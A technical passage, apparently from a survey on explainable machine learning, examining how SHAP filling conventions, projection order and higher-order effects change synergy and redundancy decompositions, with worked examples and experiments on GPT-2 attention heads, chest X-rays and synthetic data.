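The S-R-I split gives a single answer for each fitted model, but that answer depends on the convention of using projections to remove synergy before measuring redundancy. Reversing the order changes the result.

In the worked example $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, with features of +1 or −1, the usual order gives $x_1$ a synergy of 20%, no redundancy and an independence of 80%. If we instead start by projecting the SHAP vector of $x_1$ onto that of $x_2$, we get a redundancy of 4%. The part of the interaction vector at right angles to the SHAP vector of $x_2$ is $(0.2, -0.2, -0.6, 0.6)$, and projecting the SHAP vector of $x_1$ onto this part gives a synergy of 16%, which leaves independence at 80%.

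Independence is the part of a feature's SHAP vector that remains after removing everything along the interaction vector or the other feature's SHAP vector, so it is the same whichever is removed first. The three vectors therefore determine the sum of synergy and redundancy, while the order of removal determines how that sum is divided. In a partial information decomposition (PID), the data determine the difference between synergy and redundancy, and the choice of measure determines the size of each.

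Removing synergy first makes sense in this example because the features are independent and the 4% comes entirely from the interaction. But this justification relies on knowing how the features are distributed and how SHAP divides credit, not on the geometry of the vectors.

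## How the treatment of absent features changes the answer

The S-R-I split also depends on a convention for handling absent features, which applies before any projection. Every definition so far depends on what can be predicted from only some of the features, and there are three ways to estimate this: marginal filling, conditional filling and refitting.

Marginal filling shows how the trained model responds to the values it receives. Conditional filling shows what someone who knows only some of the features should expect the model to predict. Refitting shows how well a new model could predict the target from those features. König and colleagues use the fact that conditional filling and refitting give the same result when the model is the best possible predictor under squared error. For a worse model, the results can differ widely. Suppose the target is $x_1 - x_2$, where the features are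 normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, but the model returns $x_1$. Given only $x_2$, conditional filling gives the model's expected output, $0.95x_2$. A model refitted to $x_2$ predicts $-0.05x_2$, which has the opposite sign.

The main argument for marginal filling is the causal one that changing one of a model's inputs does not change the others, however strongly they are correlated in the data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* credits this argument to Janzing and colleagues, and names Aas, Frye and their colleagues as advocates of conditional filling. The paper prefers conditional filling for finding which features carry information, but says the two methods estimate different quantities and neither is always better. König and colleagues reject marginal filling because they want to learn about the data. *The Representational Limit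 of Scalar Interactions* uses marginal filling because the paper's purpose is to audit a model already in use.

### One model, three different splits

Let the model now be

$$f = x_1 - x_2,$$

with the same two features. They are nearly copies, but the prediction depends entirely on the small difference between them.

With marginal filling, an absent feature averages zero. The expected prediction is $x_1$ when only $x_1$ is known, $-x_2$ when only $x_2$ is known, and 0 when neither is. The joint effect is $(x_1 - x_2) - x_1 + x_2 + 0 = 0$, so the SHAP values are

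$$\phi_1 = x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = -x_2, \qquad \phi_{12} = 0.$$

The interaction vector is zero, so synergy is 0 by the convention adopted earlier. The two SHAP vectors have a correlation of −0.95. Redundancy is the square of that correlation, 0.90, and independence is the remaining 0.10.

With conditional filling, someone who knows $x_1$ expects $x_2$ to be $0.95x_1$, and so expects a prediction of $0.05x_1$. Someone who knows only $x_2$ expects $-0.05x_2$. The joint effect is

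$$(x_1 - x_2) - 0.05x_1 + 0.05x_2 = 0.95(x_1 - x_2),$$

and half of it is the interaction value, $\phi_{12} = 0.475(x_1 - x_2)$. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = 0.525x_1 - 0.475x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = 0.475x_1 - 0.525x_2.$$

For an observation with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1.5$, the model predicts 0.5. Marginal filling attributes 2 to $x_1$ and −1.5 to $x_2$, while conditional filling attributes 0.34 to $x_1$ and 0.16 to $x_2$. The second feature therefore lowers the prediction under marginal filling but raises it under conditional filling.

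To find the shares under conditional filling, it helps to rewrite the SHAP values in terms of the features' difference and sum, which are uncorrelated:

$$\phi_1 = 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.025(x_1 + x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = 0.5(x_1 - x_2) - 0.025(x_1 + x_2).$$

The first term follows the interaction vector, so it is the synergy part. Its variance is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 out of a total of 0.0274, so the synergy is 0.91. The remaining terms of the two features are exact opposites, so the rest is all redundancy, 0.09, and independence is 0.

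The main effects here are $0.05x_1$ and $-0.05x_2$. The interaction vector is a combination of these two, so FACET's correction reduces it to zero, and synergy is again 0 by convention. Redundancy is then the squared correlation between the full SHAP vectors. Their covariance is 0.025 − 0.0024 = 0.0226, so the correlation is 0.82, redundancy is 0.68 and independence is 0.32.

| Filling | Synergy | Redundancy | Independence |
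|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Conditional, without the correction | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Conditional, with the correction | 0 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Explained variance gives a fourth answer. Each feature alone explains 0.0025 of the total variance of 0.1, or 2.5%, and the two together explain all of it. Net cooperation is therefore +95%, nearly the largest possible.

### Why the answers disagree

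With marginal filling, the contributions follow the model's formula, which has no interaction and subtracts one large term from another. Each contribution has a variance of 1, ten times the variance of the prediction. The two almost cancel, but their redundancy is still high because the measure ignores sign.

The uncorrected conditional split comes closest to net cooperation. Each feature alone provides almost no information about the prediction, so it receives nearly all of its credit when the other feature is already known. This is synergy through suppression, which can occur without any interaction in the model.

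The correction removes that synergy because it treats suppression as the redundancy it was designed to remove. It changes only the interaction vector, so both SHAP vectors still contain $0.475(x_1 - x_2)$, each feature's half of the joint effect. This shared part now makes the features look redundant. An analyst who dropped one feature because of the 68% and refit the model would lose 97.5% of the explained variance.

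For the sum $x_1 + x_2$ at the same correlation, each feature alone explains 97.5% of the variance, so net cooperation is −95%. Yet all three rows of the table are the same for the sum as for the difference. The S-R-I split therefore can't distinguish a pair in which either feature alone is nearly sufficient from one in which neither is much use alone, whichever of these settings the analyst chooses.

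With conditional filling and no correction, the inner product of $\mathbf{p}_1$ and $\mathbf{p}_{12}$ before squaring is positive for the difference and negative for the sum. Reporting that sign beside the synergy value would distinguish the two cases.

### Inputs that never occur

The usual objection to marginal filling is that it runs the model on unrealistic inputs. In the difference model, $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by more than 1 in only 0.16% of real observations, but in 48% of the inputs that marginal filling creates by combining $x_1$ from one observation with $x_2$ from another.

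This matters because training data provide little information about how a model should behave there. Suppose a second model also returns $x_1 - x_2$, but limits the result to between −1 and 1. The two models agree on 99.84% of real observations. For the observation with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1.5$, both predict 0.5, but marginal filling gives SHAP values of 2 and −1.5 for the first model and 1.11 and −0.61 for the second. Conditional filling gives almost the same values for both models, because it rarely produces inputs that reach the limits.

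Measures based on prediction error can change even more. Stochastic Hi-Fi, the version of Hi-Fi in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, fills in absent features with background values and averages the squared error over them. If the difference model predicts its target perfectly, the error is 0 with both features present. With both absent, the method substitutes a whole background row, and the average error is 0.2. With only one present, it mixes values from two rows and the error is 2, so adding the first feature increases the error tenfold.

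| | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi, with refitting | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.095 |
| Stochastic Hi-Fi, with marginal filling | −1.8 | 0 | 3.8 |

The paper deliberately keeps negative unique parts as evidence that a feature can harm prediction in its least favourable context. This harm is specific to this model when one input is scrambled, because the feature could never harm a refitted model that was free to ignore it. The paper also acknowledges that the choice of background distribution defines what the method measures.

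The best reply to the objection is that the capped and uncapped models really are different. If one sensor fails, the model will receive the mismatched inputs that marginal filling creates, and an explanation based only on realistic inputs would not show how the model responds to them. Chen and colleagues' loan experiment, described earlier, also supports using marginal filling to predict what happens when someone changes a model's inputs.

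People may also find marginal explanations easier to follow. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested several variants with human analysts, who rated the one that draws every absent feature independently as the clearest. This variant produces even more unrealistic inputs than ordinary marginal filling, because it also breaks the relations among the absent features. An explanation rated as clear can still mislead someone who takes it as a description of the data.

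### Credit for features the model never reads

Conditional filling has the opposite problem. Suppose the model is $f = x_1$ and never reads $x_2$, which again has a correlation of 0.95 with $x_1$. Someone who knows only $x_2$ expects a prediction of $0.95x_2$, so the SHAP values are

$$\phi_1 = x_1 - 0.475x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = 0.475x_2.$$

The unread feature gets 46% of the importance, measured by root mean square. Without the correction, its synergy with $x_1$ is 100%, and with the correction, its redundancy with $x_1$ is 70%. Under marginal filling, its SHAP vector is zero, so it has no contribution to divide into synergy, redundancy and independence.

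For someone debugging the model, crediting $x_2$ is wrong. Defenders of conditional filling reply that the credit reflects the information $x_2$ carries about the prediction. That information can be useful in an audit. Ittner and colleagues list detecting "direct or indirect use of protected attributes" among the reasons to explain a model. If $x_2$ is a protected attribute and $x_1$ is a close proxy for it, marginal filling gives $x_2$ no credit, while conditional filling shows that predictions vary with it. Conditional filling can't show whether the model relies on the proxy for a legitimate reason, so an auditor needs both results.

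In practice, the conditional distribution is usually unknown and has to be estimated. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that conditional methods inherit the errors in this estimate. Suppose the correlation in the difference model is 0.95 but is estimated as 0.93. The expected prediction from $x_1$ alone becomes $0.07x_1$ instead of $0.05x_1$, and the corrected redundancy falls from 68% to 46%.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that the results are also highly sensitive to sparse data. In the extreme case, every value of a continuous feature occurs only once in the dataset. If the software fills absent features from rows with matching values, the only match is the observation itself, so each feature appears to determine the prediction alone. In a two-feature model, each feature then gets half the credit, even if the model never uses one of them. The corrected S-R-I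 split gives 100% redundancy for every pair.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models pretrained on tables to improve estimates of conditional Shapley values. *Semiparametric Inference* adds confidence intervals to a measure of importance based on conditional filling. In a simulation with 500 observations, its 95% intervals contained the true value 91–96% of the time. The five features in that simulation were independent, so the result is little evidence of how the intervals perform under strong dependence. The paper also derives a limit on the error caused by assuming the wrong form of dependence.

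*ExplainerPFN* estimates feature importance from a dataset and the model's predictions, without access to the model itself. An analyst in this position cannot run the model on new combinations of feature values, so they can only produce an explanation that describes the data.

### Options between the two

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) fills in absent features with the values they would take if someone set the known ones. If a common cause produces the correlation between two features, setting one leaves the other unchanged, and the result for a linear model matches marginal filling. If each feature affects the other, the result matches conditional filling.

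If $x_1$ affects $x_2$ but not the reverse, the rule draws an absent $x_2$ from its conditional distribution given $x_1$, and an absent $x_1$ from its marginal distribution. In the difference model, setting $x_1$ gives an expected prediction of $0.05x_1$, while setting $x_2$ gives $-x_2$. The SHAP values are $0.525x_1$ and $0.475x_1 - x_2$, and redundancy after the correction is 70%. If $x_2$ affects $x_1$ instead, the features swap roles. The data are the same in all of these cases, so the analyst has to get the causal direction from another source.

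Other methods restrict the filled values. *RelShap* (2026) describes ManifoldShap, which keeps filled inputs close to the observed data, and proposes its own rules for which combinations of values are allowed. An analyst can add these rules to either kind of filling. They help most when an exact formula links the features, such as a drilling rate and its inverse, because the absent feature then has only one possible value. They would change nothing in the difference model, where every combination is possible, though most are very unlikely.

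### What the software does

Ittner and colleagues define the restricted prediction as the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid S]$, but do not say how they calculated it in their experiment. Conditional filling can't produce their published table. Because $x_3$ is a copy of $x_2$, knowing one reveals the other. Under conditional filling, the SHAP vector of $x_1$, its main effect, and its interaction vector with $x_2$ are therefore all multiples of the same product of sines, so the correction would reduce the interaction vector to zero and give a synergy of 0, where the table has 1.00. Exact marginal filling doesn't match the table either. With the correction, it gives a synergy of 0.89 for $x_1$ with $x_2$ and 0.99 for the reverse, against the published 1.00 and 0.79.

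Papers also disagree about which method of filling in absent features is the usual one. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values* calls the conditional version standard, while *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) describes a third method, path-dependent filling, as the most widely used for tree ensembles.

The default way of filling in absent features depends on the software and on whether the user supplies background data. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, uses marginal filling. For trees, the SHAP package's documentation gives the default as "auto", which uses marginal filling (called "interventional") if the user supplies background data and path-dependent filling otherwise. This default arrived in version 0.47, which the release notes date to March 2025. The statement in *Semiparametric Inference* that recent releases default to marginal filling is therefore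 true only for users who supply background data. In shapiq, the default for trees is path-dependent, and marginal filling requires a reference dataset.

Path-dependent filling needs no background data because it uses counts stored in the tree. When the calculation reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training observations that went down it. This can amount to conditional filling for one feature in a pair and marginal filling for the other.

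For example, suppose two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree 90% of the time. A tree splits first on $x_1$ and then on $x_2$, and returns $x_1 - x_2$. For an observation with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, it predicts 1.

1. If only $x_1$ is known, the calculation enters the branch for $x_1 = 1$. In that branch, 10% of the training observations have $x_2 = 0$, so the expected prediction is 0.1, as with conditional filling.
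2. If only $x_2$ is known, the calculation follows both branches of the first split with equal weight. The expected prediction is 0.5, as with marginal filling.
3. With neither known it is 0, so the SHAP values are 0.3 for $x_1$ and 0.7 for $x_2$.

Marginal and conditional filling both give 0.5 to each feature. A tree that splits on $x_2$ first makes the same predictions but reverses the path-dependent values. Over the whole dataset, the corrected redundancy is 64% with marginal filling, 22% with conditional filling and 31% with path-dependent filling. An ensemble averages over trees with different split orders, which can reduce the imbalance, but the result still depends on the trees' structure.

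FACET inherits this choice. According to BCG X's *facet.inspection.LearnerInspector*, the software uses a tree explainer by default, but the page does not specify how absent features are filled in. Users can choose the filling method and whether to pass background data to the explainer through the settings described in BCG X's *facet.explanation.TreeExplainerFactory*. Anyone publishing a synergy or redundancy matrix should set both and report them, along with the SHAP version and whether the software applied the correction.

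## Pairs inside models with many features

Most of the worked examples so far have only two features. With more features, a pair's SHAP interaction value is an average over every set of other features that might already be known, so it includes part of any effect that needs a third feature.

### How a three-way effect enters the pair scores

Suppose a model of independent features contains a term $t$ that averages to 0 if any of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ is unknown, such as their product when each has mean 0. This term adds $t$ to the joint effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$ when $x_3$ is known, and nothing when it is unknown. SHAP weights these two cases equally, however many other features there are. The term therefore adds $\tfrac12 t$ to the pair's average joint effect and $\tfrac14 t$ to the interaction value $\phi_{12}$, which is half of that average.

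The SHAP value of $x_1$ contains $\tfrac13 t$, because Shapley's rule divides the term $t$ equally among its three features. The interaction values of $x_1$ with $x_2$ and $x_3$ contain $\tfrac14 t$ each, so its main effect must contain $-\tfrac16 t$ for the total to be $\tfrac13 t$. The "main effect" of $x_1$ can therefore depend on $x_2$ and $x_3$.

In the S-R-I split, a feature's synergy, redundancy and independence sum to 1 for each partner, but its shares with different partners can overlap and need not sum to 1. For example, if $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2x_3$ and each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1 + \tfrac13 x_1x_2x_3$, and its interaction vectors with $x_2$ and $x_3$ are identical. $x_1$ has a synergy of 10% with $x_2$ and 10% with $x_3$, but these are the same 10%, so adding them would count it twice. Redundancy can overlap too. If a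 model adds up three identical features, each is 100% redundant with both of the others.

FACET's correction can make the results much worse. For the product $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, the uncorrected synergy is 100% for every pair. But the main effect of each feature is $-\tfrac16 x_1x_2x_3$, a multiple of the interaction vector, so making the interaction vector orthogonal to it reduces the interaction vector to zero. Synergy falls to 0, and redundancy rises to 100% because the three SHAP vectors are identical, even though the features are independent and none can replace another. In a two-feature model, the correction has no effect on independent features. The error is also smaller when the function has genuine main effects. In the function with four terms, the correction removes only 5% of the interaction vector's squared length.

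Partial information decompositions have a related problem. Three sources give 18 parts but only seven equations, and six sources give 7,828,352 parts but only 63 equations. The pairs also share parts, so an analyst can't choose a split for each pair separately. Van Santen and colleagues give an example with three random bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The first source contains $a$ and $b$, the second contains $a$, the third contains $c$, and the target consists of $a$ and the exclusive-or of $b$ and $c$. The first source has one bit of redundancy with the second and one bit of synergy with the third. When the second and third are merged, the first source's net balance with them is zero, so Hi-Fi finds neither redundancy nor synergy. But the merged source still contains $a$, so any nonnegative split must count that bit as redundant.

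Such conflicts are common in simulations. In 21–79% of random three-source distributions, depending on how the researchers generated them, no nonnegative split could match Hi-Fi on every pair that Hi-Fi examines. With four sources, the range was 51–100%. It is less clear how much three-way structure real datasets contain. *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) proposes measuring how much synergy analysts lose when they fit lower-order models to data from different fields.

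### Three-input exclusive-or

A clear test of a pair score is a target with no two-way effects. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar and colleagues use three independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a target that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The expected target is 1/2 until all three inputs are known.

When the target is 1, the joint effect of the first two inputs is 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 0 if the third is unknown, and 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/2 if it is known. The Shapley interaction index, which is twice the SHAP interaction value, averages the two cases and gives 1/4. When the target is 0, the same calculation gives −1/4. Adding irrelevant features changes neither result. An analyst who reads positive values as synergy and negative values as redundancy would call the same pair synergistic for half the observations and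 redundant for the other half.

Other indices, including Shapley–Taylor and Faith-SHAP, give every pair 0 and assign the whole ±1/2 to the triple if they have a separate term for triples. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, explain that Shapley–Taylor averages over the sequences in which features arrive at the largest group size the analyst requests. If that size is two, the three pairs share the effect and each gets ±1/6.

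Aghilar and colleagues instead give each feature a uniqueness, a redundancy and a synergy, using Hi-Fi's formula on the losses of the existing model. With any input missing, the model receives a random value in its place and is wrong half the time, so the squared error averages 1/2. With all three present it is 0. An input therefore reduces the loss by 1/2 if both others are present and by nothing otherwise. Its smallest gain is 0, its gain alone is 0 and its largest gain is 1/2, which makes uniqueness 0, redundancy 0 and synergy 1/2. (Refitting would give a synergy of 1/4, because a refitted model would predict 1/2 when it lacked an input.)

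This result correctly identifies synergy but doesn't show how many features are involved, since each input of a two-input exclusive-or also has uniqueness 0, redundancy 0 and synergy 1/2. To find the number, an analyst has to check which partners were present when the largest gain occurred.

Aghilar and colleagues describe the theorem as proof of an exact failure on a minimal case, "not a universal impossibility statement". It covers targets whose structure starts at the third order, and other cases need their own analysis. A single number per triple would describe this target well, so the failure comes partly from considering only pairs.

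In experiments with networks trained on this target, the paper reports that the sizes of its three scores add up to 411 times the size of the Shapley interaction index. The theorem implies a ratio of only 2 (1/2 divided by 1/4). Averaging the index over observations before dividing would give a much larger ratio, because values of +1/4 and −1/4 cancel.

Shapley residuals offer another way to find a group of features that act together. They measure how much a feature's contribution varies with which other features are already present. In Kumar and colleagues' example, $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ with every feature equal to 1, all three Shapley values are 1. The residual of $x_1$ is zero, while those of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are not. The residual of $x_2$ and $x_3$ as a group is zero, so they interact only with each other. For a three-way product in a larger model, every pair of its features would have a non-zero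 residual and the triple would have a residual of zero. With conditional filling, dependence between features also creates residuals, so a non-zero residual doesn't show whether the cause is interaction or dependence.

### How Stochastic Hi-Fi works

Stochastic Hi-Fi replaces Hi-Fi's refitting with marginal filling in the model already in use:

1. Choose a set of features to keep, and fill in the others with values from a background row.
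2. Run the model and record its loss. Repeat this with other background rows, and store the average in a table with one entry per set.
3. For each feature, subtract entries in the table to find how much adding it reduces the loss in each context, meaning each set of other features.
4. Use Hi-Fi's formulas to turn the smallest gain, the largest gain and the gain alone into uniqueness, redundancy and synergy.
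5. For each pair, calculate how much the second feature's presence changes the first one's gain in each context. The largest increase is the pair's synergy score, and the largest decrease is its redundancy score.

A pair can have both scores above zero, because the scores may come from different contexts. With only two features there is a single context, so one score must be zero, as in Hi-Fi.

To reduce noise in the pair scores, the software uses the same background rows for the four losses in each comparison. This helps when sets that differ by one feature have more similar losses than sets that differ by two. Sharing the rows cut the variance by a factor of 3.6 in one artificial dataset, but slightly increased it for three-input exclusive-or.

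The artificial dataset has eight features: a redundant pair, a synergistic pair, one unique feature and a synergistic triple. Over five training runs, the correlation with the known roles averaged 0.98 for estimated uniqueness and 0.91 for pair synergy scores. Redundancy was much harder to recover, with correlations of 0.19 for single features and 0.26 for pairs. The single-feature correlation also varied widely between runs. This may be because a network can ignore one of two redundant features, which leaves no redundancy to find.

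### Attention heads in GPT-2

In a second experiment, the features are the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model. Attention heads move information between words. The model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. To remove a head, Aghilar and colleagues replaced its output with that output's average. They then measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one.

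Earlier research had assigned roles to the heads. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads steer the model away from it, and name-mover heads copy the answer. With ten heads, the researchers could test all 1,024 subsets, and they then repeated the analysis with 26 heads.

| Pairs of heads | Synergy (10 heads) | Redundancy (10 heads) | Synergy (26 heads) | Redundancy (26 heads) |
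|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |
| Two name-movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |

Induction and S-inhibition heads were synergistic in both analyses, which makes sense because an S-inhibition head can't steer the model away from a repetition that no other head has detected. The clear redundancy between duplicate-token and induction heads came from a single pair. The analysis of 26 heads included 12 such pairs, and their synergy was nearly as large as their redundancy.

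The researchers predicted that heads with the same role would be mainly redundant, and reported that they were. But the prediction failed in the ten-head analysis, where synergy was larger than redundancy for both name-movers and S-inhibition heads. With 26 heads, redundancy was slightly larger than synergy.

Three of the ten heads looked useless or mildly harmful alone but had substantial synergy. One name-mover had a gain of −0.24 alone and a synergy of 1.02. Testing heads one at a time would miss this synergy. "Alone" means that all the other heads on the list are absent, so the results depend on which heads are listed. One S-inhibition head's gain alone fell from 0.47 in the ten-head analysis to 0.02 in the larger one, while its synergy rose from 1.35 to 2.57.

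The starting point also affects the result. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies a model of gene activity by removing internal features from the intact model. On average, the effect of removing two features together was 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects. For three features from the same biological pathway, it was 0.59 times the sum. The paper concludes that redundancy deepens in larger groups and that there is no synergy.

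These ratios don't establish that conclusion, because a ratio below 1 can come from features that need each other. Suppose an output appears only when two features are both present. Removing either one deletes the output, and removing both has the same effect, so the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the separate effects is 0.5 even though the pair is purely synergistic. If either feature were enough to produce the output, removing one would change nothing and removing both would delete the output, so the joint effect would exceed the sum.

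### Chest X-rays

The third experiment used 880 X-rays on which annotators had drawn boxes around signs of disease. The researchers divided each image into 196 patches and tested how a neural network's output changed when patches were missing. They compared the resulting maps with a random map and with maps from three standard methods.

| Method | Deletion score (lower is better) | Overlap with the box | Highest point inside the box |
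|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic Hi-Fi | 0.269 | 0.134 | 28.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.294 | 0.114 | 33.5% |
| Random | 0.309 | 0.043 | 3.0% |
| Vanilla Gradient | 0.315 | 0.145 | 43.3% |
| GradCAM | 0.332 | 0.142 | 26.8% |

The deletion score measures how quickly the network's output falls when the highest-ranked parts of the image are removed first. Stochastic Hi-Fi had the best score, but it ranks patches by the effect of removing them, so this test suits it. The paper emphasises the 0.063 improvement over GradCAM, which did worse than the random map. The improvement over Integrated Gradients, the best of the standard methods, was 0.025.

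Stochastic Hi-Fi was less accurate at locating disease than some of the other methods. Its highest point fell inside the box less often than those of Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients, and its maps overlapped the box less than those of GradCAM and Vanilla Gradient. Aghilar and colleagues attribute the weaker overlap to the coarse grid of patches. None of the three measures tests whether the synergy and redundancy scores are correct, because nobody knows which patches are truly synergistic for this network.

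### Adding features in random order

In *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, Shamail and McWhite (2025) add features to a model one at a time in random order and record how much each reduces the squared error. For a pair, they plot one point per trial, with one feature's contribution on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The point's colour shows which feature was added first.

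If the features are redundant, only the one added earlier contributes much. Trials that added $A$ first lie along $A$'s axis and the rest lie along $B$'s axis, so the points form an L. If the features are synergistic, only the one added later contributes, which gives the same L with the colours swapped. If they are independent, order makes no difference and the two colours mix.

The L-score turns this picture into a number:

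$$L = s_A s_B\,\frac{\cos 2\theta_A - \cos 2\theta_B}{2}.$$

Here $\theta_A$ is the angle of the cloud of trials where $A$ came first, and $s_A$ is the share of its variance that lies along its main direction. For a thin horizontal cloud and a thin vertical one, the score is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which means perfect redundancy. With the clouds reversed, the score is −1, which means perfect synergy.

For the product of three features, every pair scored about −0.7. A plot of all three contributions showed that the error fell only once all three features were included, which is good evidence of a three-way effect. The pair scores alone would not have been enough, since separate two-way effects could also have produced them.

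The score can also miss synergy. Let the target be $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$, where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The first feature added contributes 0, the second 1 and the third 2. When $x_1$ comes before $x_2$, their contributions are (0, 1), (0, 2) or (1, 2), equally often. The main direction of these three points is the diagonal, so the cosine term is zero. The same is true when $x_2$ comes first. With exact contributions, every pair therefore has an L-score of 0, which indicates independence, even though every pair interacts.

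### One synergy and one redundancy total per feature

*Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) introduces PIDF, a method that gives each feature three totals instead of listing every pair. The first is the feature's mutual information with the target. The second, synergy, is the most that any set of other features can add to this. The third, redundancy, is the sum of the first two minus what the feature still adds when all the others are present.

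Suppose the target is the exclusive-or of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_3$ is a copy of $x_1$. PIDF gives $x_1$ one bit of synergy, because $x_1$ provides no information about the target alone but one bit when combined with $x_2$. It also gives $x_1$ one bit of redundancy, because $x_1$ adds nothing once $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both present. Hi-Fi would give $x_1$ the same synergy but no redundancy, because it counts as redundant only information that a feature provides alone. PIDF's result is more useful here, since either copy can supply the same synergy with $x_2$.

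To avoid testing every set of features, PIDF ranks the other features by how much information they share with the feature under study. It goes down the list and removes each one that lowers the contribution of the feature under study. This works only if the other features can't combine to duplicate information that none of them carries separately.

Housing data may violate this assumption. PIDF found synergy between longitude and latitude, as other methods did, but found ocean proximity redundant only with longitude. In König and colleagues' analysis, the two coordinates together could replace ocean proximity. If neither coordinate alone gives much information about the distance to the sea, this is the kind of redundancy that PIDF's assumption rules out.

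PIDF selected the intended features in all eight of its artificial datasets. Three of these were designed to expose weaknesses in existing methods, so they favour PIDF.

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), a later paper by the same team, calculates one synergy score for all the features together. The score averages each feature's net synergy with the rest, which needs only two information estimates per feature and one for the full set. But copies of a feature lower the average. For the exclusive-or of two inputs, the score is one bit, but it falls to 1/11 of a bit if the first input appears ten times, because each copy makes the others unnecessary.

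### The cost of looking beyond pairs

The number of pairs grows manageably, but the number of contexts does not.

| Features | Pairs | Triples | Sets of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 26 | 325 | 2,600 | 67 million |
| 196 | 19,110 | 1.2 million | about $10^{59}$ |

Testing every subset of a group of ten GPT-2 heads took about 21 minutes on one processor. At the same speed, 26 heads would take more than two and a half years. Adding features in random order requires fitting one model per step, so testing 200 of the 3.6 million possible orders of ten features takes 2,000 fits. The computation PIDF needs grows with the square of the number of features, but each information estimate requires training a neural network, and PIDF repeats the estimates to check that a difference isn't due to chance.

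Stochastic Hi-Fi needs no training, but it runs the model many times for each set. With ten features and losses between 0 and 1, Aghilar and colleagues' formula requires about 2,100 background samples per set to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every average loss is within 0.05 of its true value. That is 2.2 million runs to explain one prediction. Errors could still reach 0.1 for uniqueness and 0.2 for redundancy and synergy, though these are worst-case limits and typical errors should be smaller.

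A greedy search takes less computation, but it can miss redundancy as well as synergy. In an example from Van Santen and colleagues, the target is a copy of $x_1$, $x_3$ is a random bit, and $x_2$ is the exclusive-or of $x_1$ and $x_3$. Together, $x_2$ and $x_3$ determine $x_1$, but neither does so alone. A search that adds one partner at a time therefore stops immediately and counts the whole bit as unique to $x_1$. This result is a valid upper limit on the unique part, but the true value is zero.

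Any incomplete search has this bias. The smallest gain among the sets tested can't be below the true smallest gain, so uniqueness comes out too high and redundancy too low. The largest gain comes out too low, and so does synergy. The X-ray experiment used 1,000 sampling steps per image, and each image has about $10^{59}$ possible sets, so a patch whose estimated uniqueness is positive may have none.

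Random error has the opposite effect, because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high and the smallest too low. Suppose a feature's true gain is 0 in each of 1,000 contexts, and every estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the largest estimate is about 0.16 and the smallest is about −0.16, so a useless feature seems to have both synergy and redundancy. An analyst can check for this by re-estimating the gain with new background samples in only the contexts that produced the extremes.
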